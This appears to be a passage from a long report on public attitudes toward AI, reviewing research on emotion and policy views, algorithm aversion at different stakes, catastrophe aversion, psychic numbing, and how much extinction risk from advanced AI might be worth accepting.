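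Emotions can also predict policy views very well even when messages hardly change those emotions. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised messages about climate change with 1,654 people. A model that included five emotions explained 47% of the variation in support for climate policy. But the messages caused no significant change in fear, hope, guilt or motivation, and only made people slightly less relaxed about the future. So if the messages changed the average person's policy views at all, they didn't do so through fear. Mediation analysis is more useful for ruling out an emotional route like this than for proving that one exists.

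A better way to test whether emotion causes attitudes is to change the emotion directly. Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025) did this with videos in two online US experiments, reported in the draft paper *Emotions and Policy Views*. Negative emotions increased support for protectionism and for restricting immigration. So emotions probably can affect which policies people want, which makes it plausible that they affect views on AI too. The best evidence of this kind comes from videos unrelated to the policy, because a sad film about an immigrant or a closed factory also gives viewers information that could itself change their views.

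### Fear and anger

Measuring only "negative emotion" can hide the difference between fear and anger, which may lead people to opposite conclusions about risk.

According to appraisal theory, each emotion involves a particular view of the situation. A frightened person doesn't know what will happen and doubts that she can control it, while an angry person is more certain about what happened and holds someone responsible. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that people carry these views over into unrelated judgements. In experiments they published in 2001, fearful people were pessimistic about risks and angry people were optimistic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and other colleagues prompted a national sample of Americans to feel either fear or anger about terrorism, and those who felt fear saw greater risks.

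This is hard to explain with the affect heuristic, which treats feelings as simply good or bad. On that account, anger should make the world seem more dangerous, as fear does.

The political scientists George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen developed affective intelligence theory to explain how emotions change political behaviour. According to the theory, people mostly rely on political habits, such as voting for the same party every time, until something unfamiliar or threatening makes them anxious. They then stop, look for information and become more willing to change their minds. In later versions of the theory, angry people instead stick to their convictions and support action against whoever they blame.

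Applied to AI, the two theories would predict roughly this:

| | A person who is afraid | A person who is angry |
|---|---|---|
| How she sees the situation | Nobody knows what AI will do or how to control it | A company knowingly put people in danger |
| Her judgement of the risk (appraisal theory) | Higher | Lower |
| What she does (affective intelligence theory) | Looks for information and may change her mind | Keeps her opinion and supports penalties for the company |

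Someone could therefore want an AI company punished while thinking that a catastrophe is unlikely. A poll that measures only concern would group this person with people who are terrified of extinction and have no opinion about the company. If the theories are right, anxious people will also be much more interested than angry ones in information from a government that wants to inform the public.

The AI experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Brodeur and colleagues don't test either theory, because neither compared messages about a danger with messages about who was to blame for it. Blame may explain the results on jobs and children from Trippenbach and colleagues, since a parent whose child came to harm after using a chatbot can be angry at a company. But those topics are also closer to everyday life than extinction is, which could also explain the results without any role for blame.

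*Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era* mentions earlier research in which people who felt strong anger and less hope supported AI more after exposure to information sources. Appraisal theory could explain this finding if anger made the risks seem smaller. The finding fits less well with the idea that anger makes people ignore new information. The paper's one-sentence summary of the research leaves out what these people were angry about, which could have been the state of hospitals or of politics.

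Evidence from other issues is mixed. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 418 people in Britain about ten emotions and their views on climate change. People who felt more fear supported climate policies more, people who felt more dread supported them less, and anger was not detectably related to support. Dread here means the emotion, not the set of hazard qualities that risk researchers also call dread. Because fear and dread are so alike, the result for dread may depend on comparing people who were equally afraid. The odd result for fear in the survey on the singularity depended on a similar comparison.

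*Threat and blame frames in political rhetoric about societal issues* describes a design that would suit AI better. In its first study, 1,825 Dutch adults each watched a video of about 100 seconds on immigration, climate change or health care, then reported their emotions. The video was neutral, emphasised a threat or blamed someone. A version for AI could show one group a system that its makers can't control, and another a company that released a system after its own engineers had warned against it. Researchers could then ask both groups how likely a catastrophe is, whether the company should be penalised, and whether they would like to read more. If both theories are right, the first group should think a catastrophe more likely and be more interested in reading further, while the second should support a penalty more strongly.

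## Whether people accept AI less when a decision matters more

A hospital can use software to plan meals and to read brain scans, but a misread scan is much worse than a poorly planned meal. If fear makes people neglect probabilities, as Sunstein argues, they may be most reluctant to rely on AI where a mistake would be worst, even if AI makes fewer mistakes than a doctor. If people instead weigh benefits and risks, they should prefer whichever of the two is more accurate, and care more about accuracy as the stakes rise. Someone who thinks a human should be responsible for grave decisions might refuse to let AI read the scan, however accurate it has been.

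Researchers have tested this mostly by asking people to choose between a human and an algorithm, a procedure a computer follows to turn data into an answer. They call it "algorithm aversion" when people prefer the human. Some use the term for any dislike of algorithms, but Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, reserve it for people who reject an algorithm although they know it would do better. The distinction matters because preferring a doctor to an untested program can be sensible.

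People seem to judge algorithms more harshly than humans for making mistakes. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes an experiment by Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol in which people made 14 forecasts about hospital operations, with advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone got bad advice. After that, people advised by the computer reduced their reliance on advice more than people advised by a person. The usual explanation is that people expect humans to make mistakes but machines to be perfect.

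But people sometimes rely more on advice from an algorithm than from a person. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises experiments that found this when people estimated something they saw, forecast the popularity of songs, or predicted romantic matches. When 119 researchers who study judgement saw the materials for the romance experiment, they predicted the opposite result. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

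Higher stakes could make people more or less willing to accept AI, and *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) gives reasons for both. People care more about accuracy when a decision is important, which favours an algorithm they believe is accurate. But important decisions are probably also more emotional, and people tend to think humans are better at emotional decisions.

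### Six services with the same odds

In November 2020, Filiz and colleagues asked 143 students at Ostfalia University in Germany to imagine running a business that offered one of six services. Each student chose whether an algorithm or human experts should provide the service. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students drew a card with those odds of winning and earned €4 if they won, whichever service they had. Choosing the experts therefore cost them 40 cents on average.

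Before choosing, the students rated how serious the decision was, from 0 to 10. These are the average ratings and the choices that Filiz and colleagues report:

| Service | Seriousness | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.42 | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Selecting recipes | 7.87 | 9 of 23 (39%) |
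| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 6 of 25 (24%) |

Across the three most serious services, 49% of students chose the experts, compared with 29% across the other three, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 36). The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they thought people would pay more attention to the odds when more depended on the decision. They call the result "the tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people turned down the better option most often where failure would do the most damage.

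But the six services differ in many other ways. People are used to computers forecasting the weather, but in 2020 few had ridden in a driverless car. Some may think that a person accused of a crime is owed a human's attention, regardless of how often the human is right. The ratings are also a little strange, because students gave recipes nearly 8 out of 10 for seriousness. They may have been thinking of what failure would do to the business, not to the customer.

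The researchers also compared individual ratings with choices, and found that each extra point of seriousness was associated with a drop of 3.9 percentage points in the share choosing the algorithm. The three most serious services had an average rating of 9.00 and the others 6.54, so seriousness would account for about 9.6 percentage points (2.46 × 3.9) of the 20-point gap. The rest could come from other differences between the services, although random error in the ratings would also make seriousness look less important than it is.

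To rule out other explanations, Filiz and colleagues tried all ten ways of dividing the six services into two groups of three. Dividing them by seriousness produced a larger difference than any other division, including those based on how familiar the task is or how much it needs human skills. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the services differed for reasons unrelated to seriousness, that division would have a one in ten chance of producing the largest difference.

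### Changing only the consequences

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) fixed this problem in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* by using a single decision. In spring 2024, 150 students at the same university imagined managing a large company and facing a complicated decision. They could follow a respected management consultant, who was right in 60 out of 100 such cases, or a specialised computer program, which was right in 70. Half read that the decision would barely change turnover and profit. The other half read that success would improve both significantly, while failure would cut them dramatically and might destroy the company.

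At low stakes, 13 of 75 students chose the consultant (17.3%). At high stakes, 23 of 75 did (30.7%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.133 ± 1.96 × √(0.173 × 0.827/75 + 0.307 × 0.693/75) = 0.133 ± 0.135

or from −0.2 to 26.8 percentage points. The higher stakes may therefore have made no difference, or they may have moved more than a quarter of the students. The result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The researchers had predicted the direction this time, and a one-sided test would give 0.028. It's reasonable to think that stakes probably had some effect here, but nobody should be confident about its size.

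The researchers put more weight on the 99 business students, who may have understood the situation better. Among them, the share choosing the consultant rose from 6 of 52 (11.5%) at low stakes to 17 of 47 (36.2%) at high stakes (p = 0.008). But the hypothesis was about all students, and researchers who look at several subgroups will often find a striking result in one of them. Subtracting the business students from the totals shows that the share fell among the other students, from 7 of 23 (30%) to 6 of 28 (21%).

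Perhaps only people who know something about business respond to a threat to a company, or perhaps chance made the effect look too large in one group and too small in the other. Researchers could find out by recruiting both kinds of student for a new experiment and predicting the difference in advance. The two p-values seem to come from different versions of the test. The figure of 0.008 fits a version with a correction for small samples, and the same correction would raise the p-value for all 150 students from 0.056 to 0.085.

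The stakes in this experiment were imaginary. Every student could win €1 whether the stakes were high or low, so choosing the consultant cost 10 cents on average in both cases. Filiz and colleagues didn't raise the payment along with the stakes because each student saw only one version and wouldn't have noticed a difference. A manager whose own job depended on the company might think harder about the odds, and might also be more frightened.

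### Why caution doesn't justify choosing the expert

With either the consultant or the program, the company succeeds or fails, and only the chance of each differs. Being more careful with new technology therefore doesn't favor the consultant here, even though it may seem natural when a company could collapse.

Let *G* be how much the manager values success and *B* how much she values failure. Her expected value is 0.7*G* + 0.3*B* with the program and 0.6*G* + 0.4*B* with the consultant. The difference is

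0.1 × (*G* − *B*)

Anyone who prefers success to failure gains from choosing the program, however much they hate risk. The gain grows with the stakes, because the extra ten percentage points in the chance of success are worth more when the gap between success and failure is larger. People who are terrified of ruin therefore have the strongest reason to choose the program.

Caution can make sense when a person is deciding whether to take a risk at all. Suppose a woman has 100 units of wealth and values it by its logarithm, which means that each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. She can make a bet that she has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing. If she stakes 10 units, her expected value is

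0.6 × ln 110 + 0.4 × ln 90 = 4.620

which is better than keeping her 100 units (ln 100 = 4.605). If she stakes 50 units, it is

0.6 × ln 150 + 0.4 × ln 50 = 4.571

which is worse. On average, the larger bet would earn her 10 units and the smaller one only 2, but losing half of what she owns would hurt her more than gaining the same amount would help. She should accept the bet up to a stake of about 39 units and refuse it beyond that. She hasn't neglected the probabilities or misjudged anything. The odds are the same, and she is right to accept at low stakes and refuse at high stakes.

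If she had to stake the 50 units and could only choose between a 60% and a 70% chance of winning, she should take the 70%. The better odds would be worth 0.110 to her on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.020 if the stake were 10 units. She should therefore be more cautious about making large bets, but keener to use the algorithm when she has to make one.

A student might still choose the consultant because she doesn't believe the program's reported record. She might estimate that the program is right only 58% of the time, slightly below the consultant's 60%. This would explain why some students chose the consultant, but not why more of them did when the company was in danger, unless higher stakes made them more suspicious of the program.

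She might also worry about blame. If she ruins the company by following a respected consultant's advice, she can say that anyone would have done the same. That defense is harder to make if she followed a computer program, and it matters more when the company could collapse. Renier and colleagues found that people blamed a human more than an algorithm for the same mistake, and they cite research suggesting that patients prefer human recommendations partly because it is easier to shift responsibility to a human. So choosing the consultant could be sensible for the manager, though bad for the company. The instructions didn't mention blame, but students may have imagined it.

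Probability neglect could also explain the result, if the thought of a bankrupt company distracted students from the difference between 60% and 70%. Or students may have believed that a person should be responsible for decisions that could cost other people their jobs. Filiz and colleagues didn't ask students how they felt or why they made their choices, so their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

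### Threats to the self

When people decide about their own lives, a wrong choice can also threaten how they see themselves, which psychologists call a self-threat. A man who loses his savings on bad advice, for example, may also feel like a fool. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with almost 4,000 consumers for *Navigating uncertainty* and concluded that high stakes make people more reluctant to take advice from AI because they feel this threat. The effect appeared in several kinds of decision, so it is less likely to depend on one unusual scenario.

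The sample is much larger than either of Filiz's, and it adds consumers to the evidence from German students. The effect is better supported than self-threat as its explanation, since people who feel threatened may be those who already expect the AI to fail. Self-threat also doesn't fit the company experiment well, since the students had no savings or health to lose and knew the company didn't exist.

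People may be less willing to accept AI advice when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes research in which people rated health plans from AI as highly as plans from humans when they didn't have to act on them, but were more likely to adopt a plan if a human recommended it. A survey that asks only for ratings could therefore miss some of people's reluctance to follow AI advice.

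Frank and colleagues recommend that companies combine AI with human agents. If people mainly want someone to share the responsibility or reassure them, adding a human might be enough, even if that person rarely changes the AI's advice.

### Evidence that stakes make no difference, or help AI

Renier and colleagues varied the stakes without changing the task. People in Ireland, Britain and the United States read about John, who was wrongly turned down for a job or a mortgage. In some versions a human made the mistake and in others an algorithm did, and the consequences for John were either mild or severe. The analysis included 709 people.

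People found the algorithm's mistake less acceptable than the human's, at 2.59 against 2.81 on a five-point scale. They were also more willing to stop using the algorithm (3.38) than to fire the human (2.44), though firing is harsher because a person loses their income. But more severe consequences didn't turn people against the algorithm in particular. Only one of the tests for whether severity or the type of decision changed the gap between human and algorithm was significant. It showed that when the consequences were severe, people were less inclined to say the human should get more training, while their wish to improve the algorithm stayed the same. With several such tests for each of nine outcomes, we'd expect about one false positive.

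This is evidence against a large effect of stakes, but it doesn't directly contradict Filiz and colleagues. Renier and colleagues asked how people react after something has gone wrong, not whom they would choose beforehand. Losing a mortgage is also less serious than a missed tumour. Only about a quarter of the participants read about a human, so the experiment would probably have missed an extra penalty of 0.2 standard deviations for algorithms.

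Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, found less distrust of AI where the stakes were highest. In spring 2024, 1,491 American adults read three short texts, one on language, one on medicine and one on dating. By random assignment, all three were about advances in AI or all three were about other scientific advances. After each text, people said how much they trusted the advance. This is how much less they trusted the AI ones:

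| Field | AI advance | Other advance | Gap in trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Detecting cervical cancer from images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Language | The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 |
| Dating | Chatbots as romantic partners | Brain chemicals involved in love | 1.22 |

The gap was not widest in medicine, as it should have been if higher stakes always made people warier of AI. But the texts used for comparison weren't equally easy to trust. A discovery about brain chemicals requires nothing of readers, while many people find a chatbot girlfriend sad or creepy, so the large gap in dating may have little to do with low stakes. The mRNA treatment had only been through preclinical studies, and some Americans may distrust mRNA because of the arguments over Covid vaccines. That would make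 the gap in medicine look small even if people didn't trust the AI much.

Both medical texts were about cancers that affect women, which allows a rough check on whether personal stakes matter. The gap in medicine was 0.35 standard deviations among women and only 0.03 among men. But women also had a wider gap than men in language (0.88 versus 0.54), where nobody's health was at risk. Women in this sample seem to have been warier of AI in general, so the difference in medicine may not be due to personal stakes.

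High stakes include what people can gain, which may help explain the medical result. Software that finds cancer early could save a life. In Nikolova and Angrisani's mediation analysis, differences in excitement accounted for 0.110 of the gap in medicine and differences in fear for only 0.017, while in language fear was the largest factor, at 0.120. Mediation analysis can't show that excitement causes trust, but the result fits the idea that people facing an illness think about the cure as well as the danger. Students in Filiz and colleagues' second experiment had less to hope for, since the best outcome was a significant rise in profit and the worst was the end of the company.

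### What hundreds of experiments show together

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on its scenario, so it helps to average over many experiments. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that responses to AI were on average slightly more negative than responses to humans (*d* = −0.21). The results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a strong preference for humans to a fairly strong preference for AI.

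*Not all AI is created equal*, from the business school Esade, quotes Ana Valenzuela, one of the three researchers, as saying that responses were most negative in high-stakes areas such as transport, law and social welfare. The averages were −0.80 for transport, −0.45 for law and public safety, and −0.40 for social welfare, compared with −0.12 for operations and management, the least negative area. Health care doesn't fit the pattern. Its average was −0.19, almost the same as the −0.18 for entertainment and lifestyle, although a wrong diagnosis is much worse than a bad film recommendation. The transport average comes from only seven results.

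A more direct comparison groups all the results by how much depended on the task. The average was −0.28 for tasks with serious consequences and −0.17 for the rest. The difference of 0.11 is small and could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The difference in the company experiment was about 0.4 on the same scale. Small experiments often overestimate effects, so the true effect of stakes is probably well below that, though it could still be larger in some situations than in others.

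Even the 0.11 may not be due to the stakes. People were averse to AI when the alternative was a human expert (−0.27) but not when it was an amateur (0.01). Important tasks usually have experts, such as doctors and judges, so people may prefer humans for these tasks because experts are available. Responses were also much worse when AI acted largely on its own (−0.28) than when its role was limited (−0.05). If studies of important decisions tend to describe AI that makes them alone, the comparison will mix the effect of the stakes with the effect of losing control.

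Zehnle and colleagues also report that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, which is a reason not to treat imaginary choices as a guide to real life. The individual comparisons are less clear, though. Responses were a little less negative when participants' choices affected their pay (−0.16 compared with −0.22) but slightly more negative in the field than elsewhere (−0.25 compared with −0.21). Neither difference was significant, and only 21 of the 440 results came from field settings. Aversion has also weakened over time, and judgements of AI's competence have become about neutral in recent studies.

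*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of 442 results from 163 studies and 82,078 people, offers a reason why stakes might matter only sometimes. It proposes that people consider whether AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether they need to be treated as individuals. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable and saw no need for personal treatment (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50).

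On this theory, a patient could let AI measure her tumour but want a doctor to decide on the treatment, even if both tasks were a matter of life and death, because she thinks her case is different from other people's. The theory also fits Filiz's two experiments, in which most students chose the algorithm because they knew it was better. It could explain the effect of stakes too, if people feel that an important decision is unique and deserves individual attention. That is a guess, and researchers would have to test it by measuring how unique a decision seems to people at low and high stakes.

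The two meta-analyses have conflicting findings about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to AI in physical form, while *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that the preference for AI is stronger with physical robots than with intangible algorithms. Both teams drew on research comparing AI with humans, so they probably included many of the same studies. They may have sorted those studies differently or measured different things. Either way, the conflict is a reason to be careful with subgroup comparisons in both meta-analyses, including those between high and low stakes.

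### From choosing an adviser to developing advanced AI

Overall, higher stakes probably make people slightly more likely to prefer a human to AI, with large exceptions where AI might give them something they badly want. The effect seems too small and irregular to predict how a particular person will feel about a particular use of AI. It is also too small to explain why a majority of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

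More importantly, choosing an adviser differs from deciding whether to develop a new technology. In Filiz's experiments, someone had to read the scans or run the company, and the only question was who would do it better. Someone who opposes advanced AI usually wants people not to take an avoidable risk, rather than wanting a less accurate expert to do the same job. Her choice is more like the woman's choice of whether to bet 50 units. She can accept AI that reads scans and reject advanced AI without contradicting herself, and it would be wrong to call her averse to algorithms in the strict sense.

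The gamble is only a rough model of her position. The woman knew she had a 60% chance of winning, but nobody knows the odds that advanced AI will go well. She was also betting her own money, while a company that develops advanced AI puts other people at risk, and in the worst case a whole society. An experiment about a consultant can't show how people respond to that kind of risk.

Most of the students chose a program they knew was better at one kind of decision, but people may respond differently to AI that is better than humans at almost everything. The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as Better Than Humans* reports four experiments which found that advertising AI as better than humans can make people feel that humanity is under threat, particularly if they are already anxious about AI. The researchers suggest presenting AI as built for a specific task and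 not conscious. A company could describe scan-reading software that way, but hardly advanced AI, which by definition isn't limited to one task. So evidence that a system is very capable could make someone more willing to use it but also more worried about it being built.

Some people think that advanced AI will exist whatever their own country does. Since they don't think their country can refuse the gamble, they are choosing between developers, as in the experiments. If they believe that a domestic company would be more careful than a foreign rival, higher stakes give them a stronger reason to support the domestic company. Several of the Americans who mentioned keeping up with China in the CBS News poll may have reasoned this way. Two people can be equally afraid of advanced AI and equally good at weighing odds, but disagree about developing it because they disagree about whether anyone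 can stop it.

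## Whether people reject technologies that could bring catastrophe

Countries can refuse to build nuclear power stations, and opponents of advanced AI hope that countries can refuse to build it too. It is hard to ask people directly how much risk they will take for a new technology, so early researchers looked at the risks people already lived with.

### Starr's accident records

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He estimated how likely people were to die from things such as commercial flying and electric power, and how much money each was worth to them. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, summarise what he found. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, and the risk they accepted rose roughly with the third power of the benefit:

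accepted risk = *k* × benefit³

People accept 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. If the benefit doubles, they accept eight times the risk. For people to accept it, a technology that nobody can opt out of, as advanced AI might be, would have to be 1,000 times safer than a sport with the same benefit.

Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and got different curves. Part of his evidence was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more, but miners would earn something even if the work were safe. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work, the extra pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk, not the third-power relationship Starr had found. For voluntary activities, the best-fitting power was 1.8. For involuntary ones, Starr had only four data points, and he had placed one, natural hazards, arbitrarily because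 it has no benefit. The other three gave a power of about 6. The two new curves cross, so they don't support a constant thousandfold gap either.

Starr's numbers also depend on how he valued the benefits. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much poorer the country would be without it. Otway and Cohen show that an equally reasonable method gives at most about $100. If risk rises with the cube of benefit, a tenfold change in benefit means a thousandfold change in risk, so the choice of method matters as much as the whole difference between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen still thought that people care about having control over a risk, and they noted that Starr had attached proper caveats to his results.

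A deeper problem is that accident records show how dangerous a technology was, while people decided whether to accept it based on how dangerous it seemed. People who lived beside a leaking factory for 30 years without knowing about the leak didn't accept the risk from it in any useful sense.

Starr thought society had reached an acceptable balance of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. That is plausible for cars, because engineers can study a crash and design a better seat belt. But if advanced AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, so past technologies are very weak evidence of how much risk of extinction people would accept.

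### One large accident or many small ones

People who particularly dislike catastrophes would think one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. Researchers call this catastrophe aversion. It differs from wanting fewer deaths, since the total is the same either way.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, explain it with the American president and vice president, who don't fly together. Suppose any flight has a probability *p* of crashing. If they share a plane, both die with probability *p*. If they fly separately, exactly one dies with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and both die with probability *p*². The expected number of deaths is 2*p* in both cases:

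2 × *p* = 1 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2 × *p*²

Putting a country's two leaders on separate planes makes it more likely that at least one dies but much less likely that the country loses both. A family may prefer to fly together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four planes is defective, but not which one. If each takes a different plane, one of them will certainly die and the others will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that nobody dies and a one-in-four chance that they all die, leaving none of them to grieve. Schelling thought society should let them fly together.

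It isn't obvious that people should be averse to catastrophes, and mostly they don't seem to be. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys in which people made choices about other people's lives. In 13 of the results, people preferred the option with the greater risk of many deaths at once. In three they preferred the option with the lower risk, and the other three were mixed.

In one of these studies, by Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, 222 people considered whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% chose preventing large accidents. In a Swedish survey on traffic safety, the public also preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each. Officials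 were evenly divided, with about 40% on each side.

Some of the 13 results are weaker than they look. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people to imagine a disease on an island where 100 people were at risk and there was too little serum. They could give everyone the same low dose, which would leave each person with a 10% chance of dying. Or they could give it all to the 50 northerners, who would then face a 5% chance while the southerners faced 15%. Both options have 10 expected deaths, and all but one of the participants chose to treat everyone alike. This counts as accepting catastrophe because equal treatment spreads the possible death tolls slightly more widely. But the standard deviations are

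equal doses: √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3.00

northerners only: √(50 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 2.96

Nobody would choose between the options because of a difference that small. People said equal doses were fairer, which is surely why they chose them.

The wording of a risk also strongly affects whether people accept it. In a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme certainly leaves 400 dead, and the other has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. Only 22% of people chose the certain result when the programmes were described in terms of deaths, compared with 72% when they were described in terms of lives saved. When James Druckman later mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose it. An AI company that talks about the lives its systems will save may therefore get a different answer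 about the same gamble than a campaigner who talks about the deaths they could cause.

Two of the three results in favour of catastrophe aversion are also doubtful. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked whether it was better for one unidentified person out of 100 to die for certain or for each of the 100 to face a separate 1% risk of death. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 participants chose the certain death, but in a later repetition 42 of 53 preferred the separate risks. The other doubtful result comes from 22 senior French officials. They were responsible for local safety, so they may have been thinking about what would happen to them after a disaster.

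In the third study, by Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues, participants said how much they would pay to reduce the risk of death from fossil fuels and nuclear power. They focused on how many people a nuclear accident would kill rather than how likely it was. Rheinberger used a similar method for road accidents and found no catastrophe aversion. Other differences between the two studies could explain the contrast, but it fits the older finding that people dread nuclear power, partly because those in danger have no control over it. This suggests that people may object more to the kind of catastrophe a technology could cause than to the number of deaths at once. If so, the London results are a poor guide to attitudes toward advanced AI, because the kind of catastrophe AI could cause is more like a nuclear accident than a rail accident.

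Another reason for caution is that most of these surveys described dangers to fewer than 1,000 people. A few described much larger dangers, and Sunstein's went furthest, with risks of up to 200 million deaths. Even there, people preferred to reduce the smaller and more certain harms. Sunstein thinks this is a mistake, arguing that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population when he wrote, would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. This seems right, because a country that lost most of its population could also lose its hospitals, farms and government, which would survive the loss of 200 people. Two options with the same expected deaths can therefore differ in expected harm.

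### Why feelings don't keep up with the death toll

People may accept large disasters in these surveys because they can't feel how large the disasters are. Paul Slovic calls this psychic numbing. *The elusive power of the individual victim* summarises his explanation that people can pay attention to one person in need and picture her situation, so they feel strongly and want to help, but a statistic is harder to picture.

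Rheinberger's study of road accidents gives an idea of the size of the effect. He assumed that people judge an accident with *d* deaths to be as bad as *d* to the power of some number, and estimated this number at 0.84. An accident that kills six people then counts as much as

6^0.84 = 4.5

accidents that kill one each. If the same formula held for all 8 billion people alive, extinction would count about as much as 210 million separate deaths. Nobody should take that figure seriously, since the study was about a few deaths a year, but it shows how much a slight numbing could matter at this scale.

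*Pseudoinefficacy* describes a mild form of numbing, in which people value two lives less than twice as much as one, and a strong form, in which they value two lives less than one. The evidence for the strong form is shaky. *The elusive power of the individual victim* compared charity appeals about one victim with appeals about many and did not find a difference in how well they worked. The mild form has some support from brain research. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* found that brain responses weakened as the number of lives at risk rose.

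*Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* cites a study by Sudeep Bhatia and colleagues, who found fear and anger more often in news and social media posts that mentioned fewer deaths. But posts about one death are often about a murder, while posts about thousands are often about a disease or a famine, so the cause of death may matter more than the number.

Most research on numbing concerns sympathy for strangers, but a person who fears extinction from AI is one of the possible victims. She can be terrified for her daughter without feeling anything for 8 billion people. Yet she would be about as afraid for her daughter if AI threatened only her own city, so her fear is a poor measure of how much worse extinction would be.

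Sunstein's view that fear makes people overreact may not hold for the largest disasters. If fear hardly depends on how likely an outcome is, people will worry too much about improbable disasters, but they will worry too little about the largest ones if fear also hardly depends on how many people would die. Extinction from AI may be both improbable and enormous, and we can't tell from the experiments which error is bigger.

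### How people judge human extinction

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because humanity could recover from the smaller one.

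In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare human extinction with a catastrophe that left some survivors. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but most didn't find it uniquely bad compared with the other catastrophe. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. Few people care more about animals than about humans, so the difference may arise because people think of the deaths when they read about a human catastrophe, but of losing the species when they read about an animal one.

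Prompting people to consider the long-term consequences had a similar effect, and so did telling them that humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future. The answers therefore depend on what participants have in mind, and many had probably never thought about the question. Someone who worries about extinction from AI may mainly fear that she and everyone she knows will die. She can badly want to prevent that without having any opinion about people in the distant future.

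### How much risk of extinction would be worth taking

Suppose a woman has to decide whether advanced AI should be built. Let *V*₀ be the value of the future without it, *V*₁ the value of the future with it if all goes well, and *p* the probability that it causes extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, she should accept AI when

(1 − *p*)*V*₁ > *V*₀

The highest risk she should accept is therefore

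*p* = 1 − *V*₀/*V*₁

If AI would make the future 10% better, the limit on acceptable risk is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%, and it rises to 50% if the future would be 100% better. These risks are high, and most people would be horrified by a company that took either of them. But a future that is 100% better is not the same as one in which everyone is twice as rich, because extra money is worth less to people who already have a lot.

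The economist Charles Jones works out how much this matters in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Let *c* be a person's consumption compared with today, so that *c* is now 1. These are two ways to value a year of life:

slow loss of value: *u* = 6 + ln *c*

fast loss of value: *u* = 7 − 1/*c*

Both give 6 today. With the first formula, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount, about 0.7. With the second, the first doubling adds 0.5 and the next only 0.25, and a person can never get above 7 however rich she becomes. Putting these values into the limit above gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction:

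| How quickly wealth loses value | Wealth doubles | Wealth grows tenfold | Wealth grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 10% | 28% | 100% |
| Fast | 8% | 13% | 14% |

The two formulas give nearly the same result for a modest gain, but very different results for the enormous wealth that some people expect from advanced AI. A person who follows the first would risk almost certain extinction for a large enough fortune, while a person who follows the second would never accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

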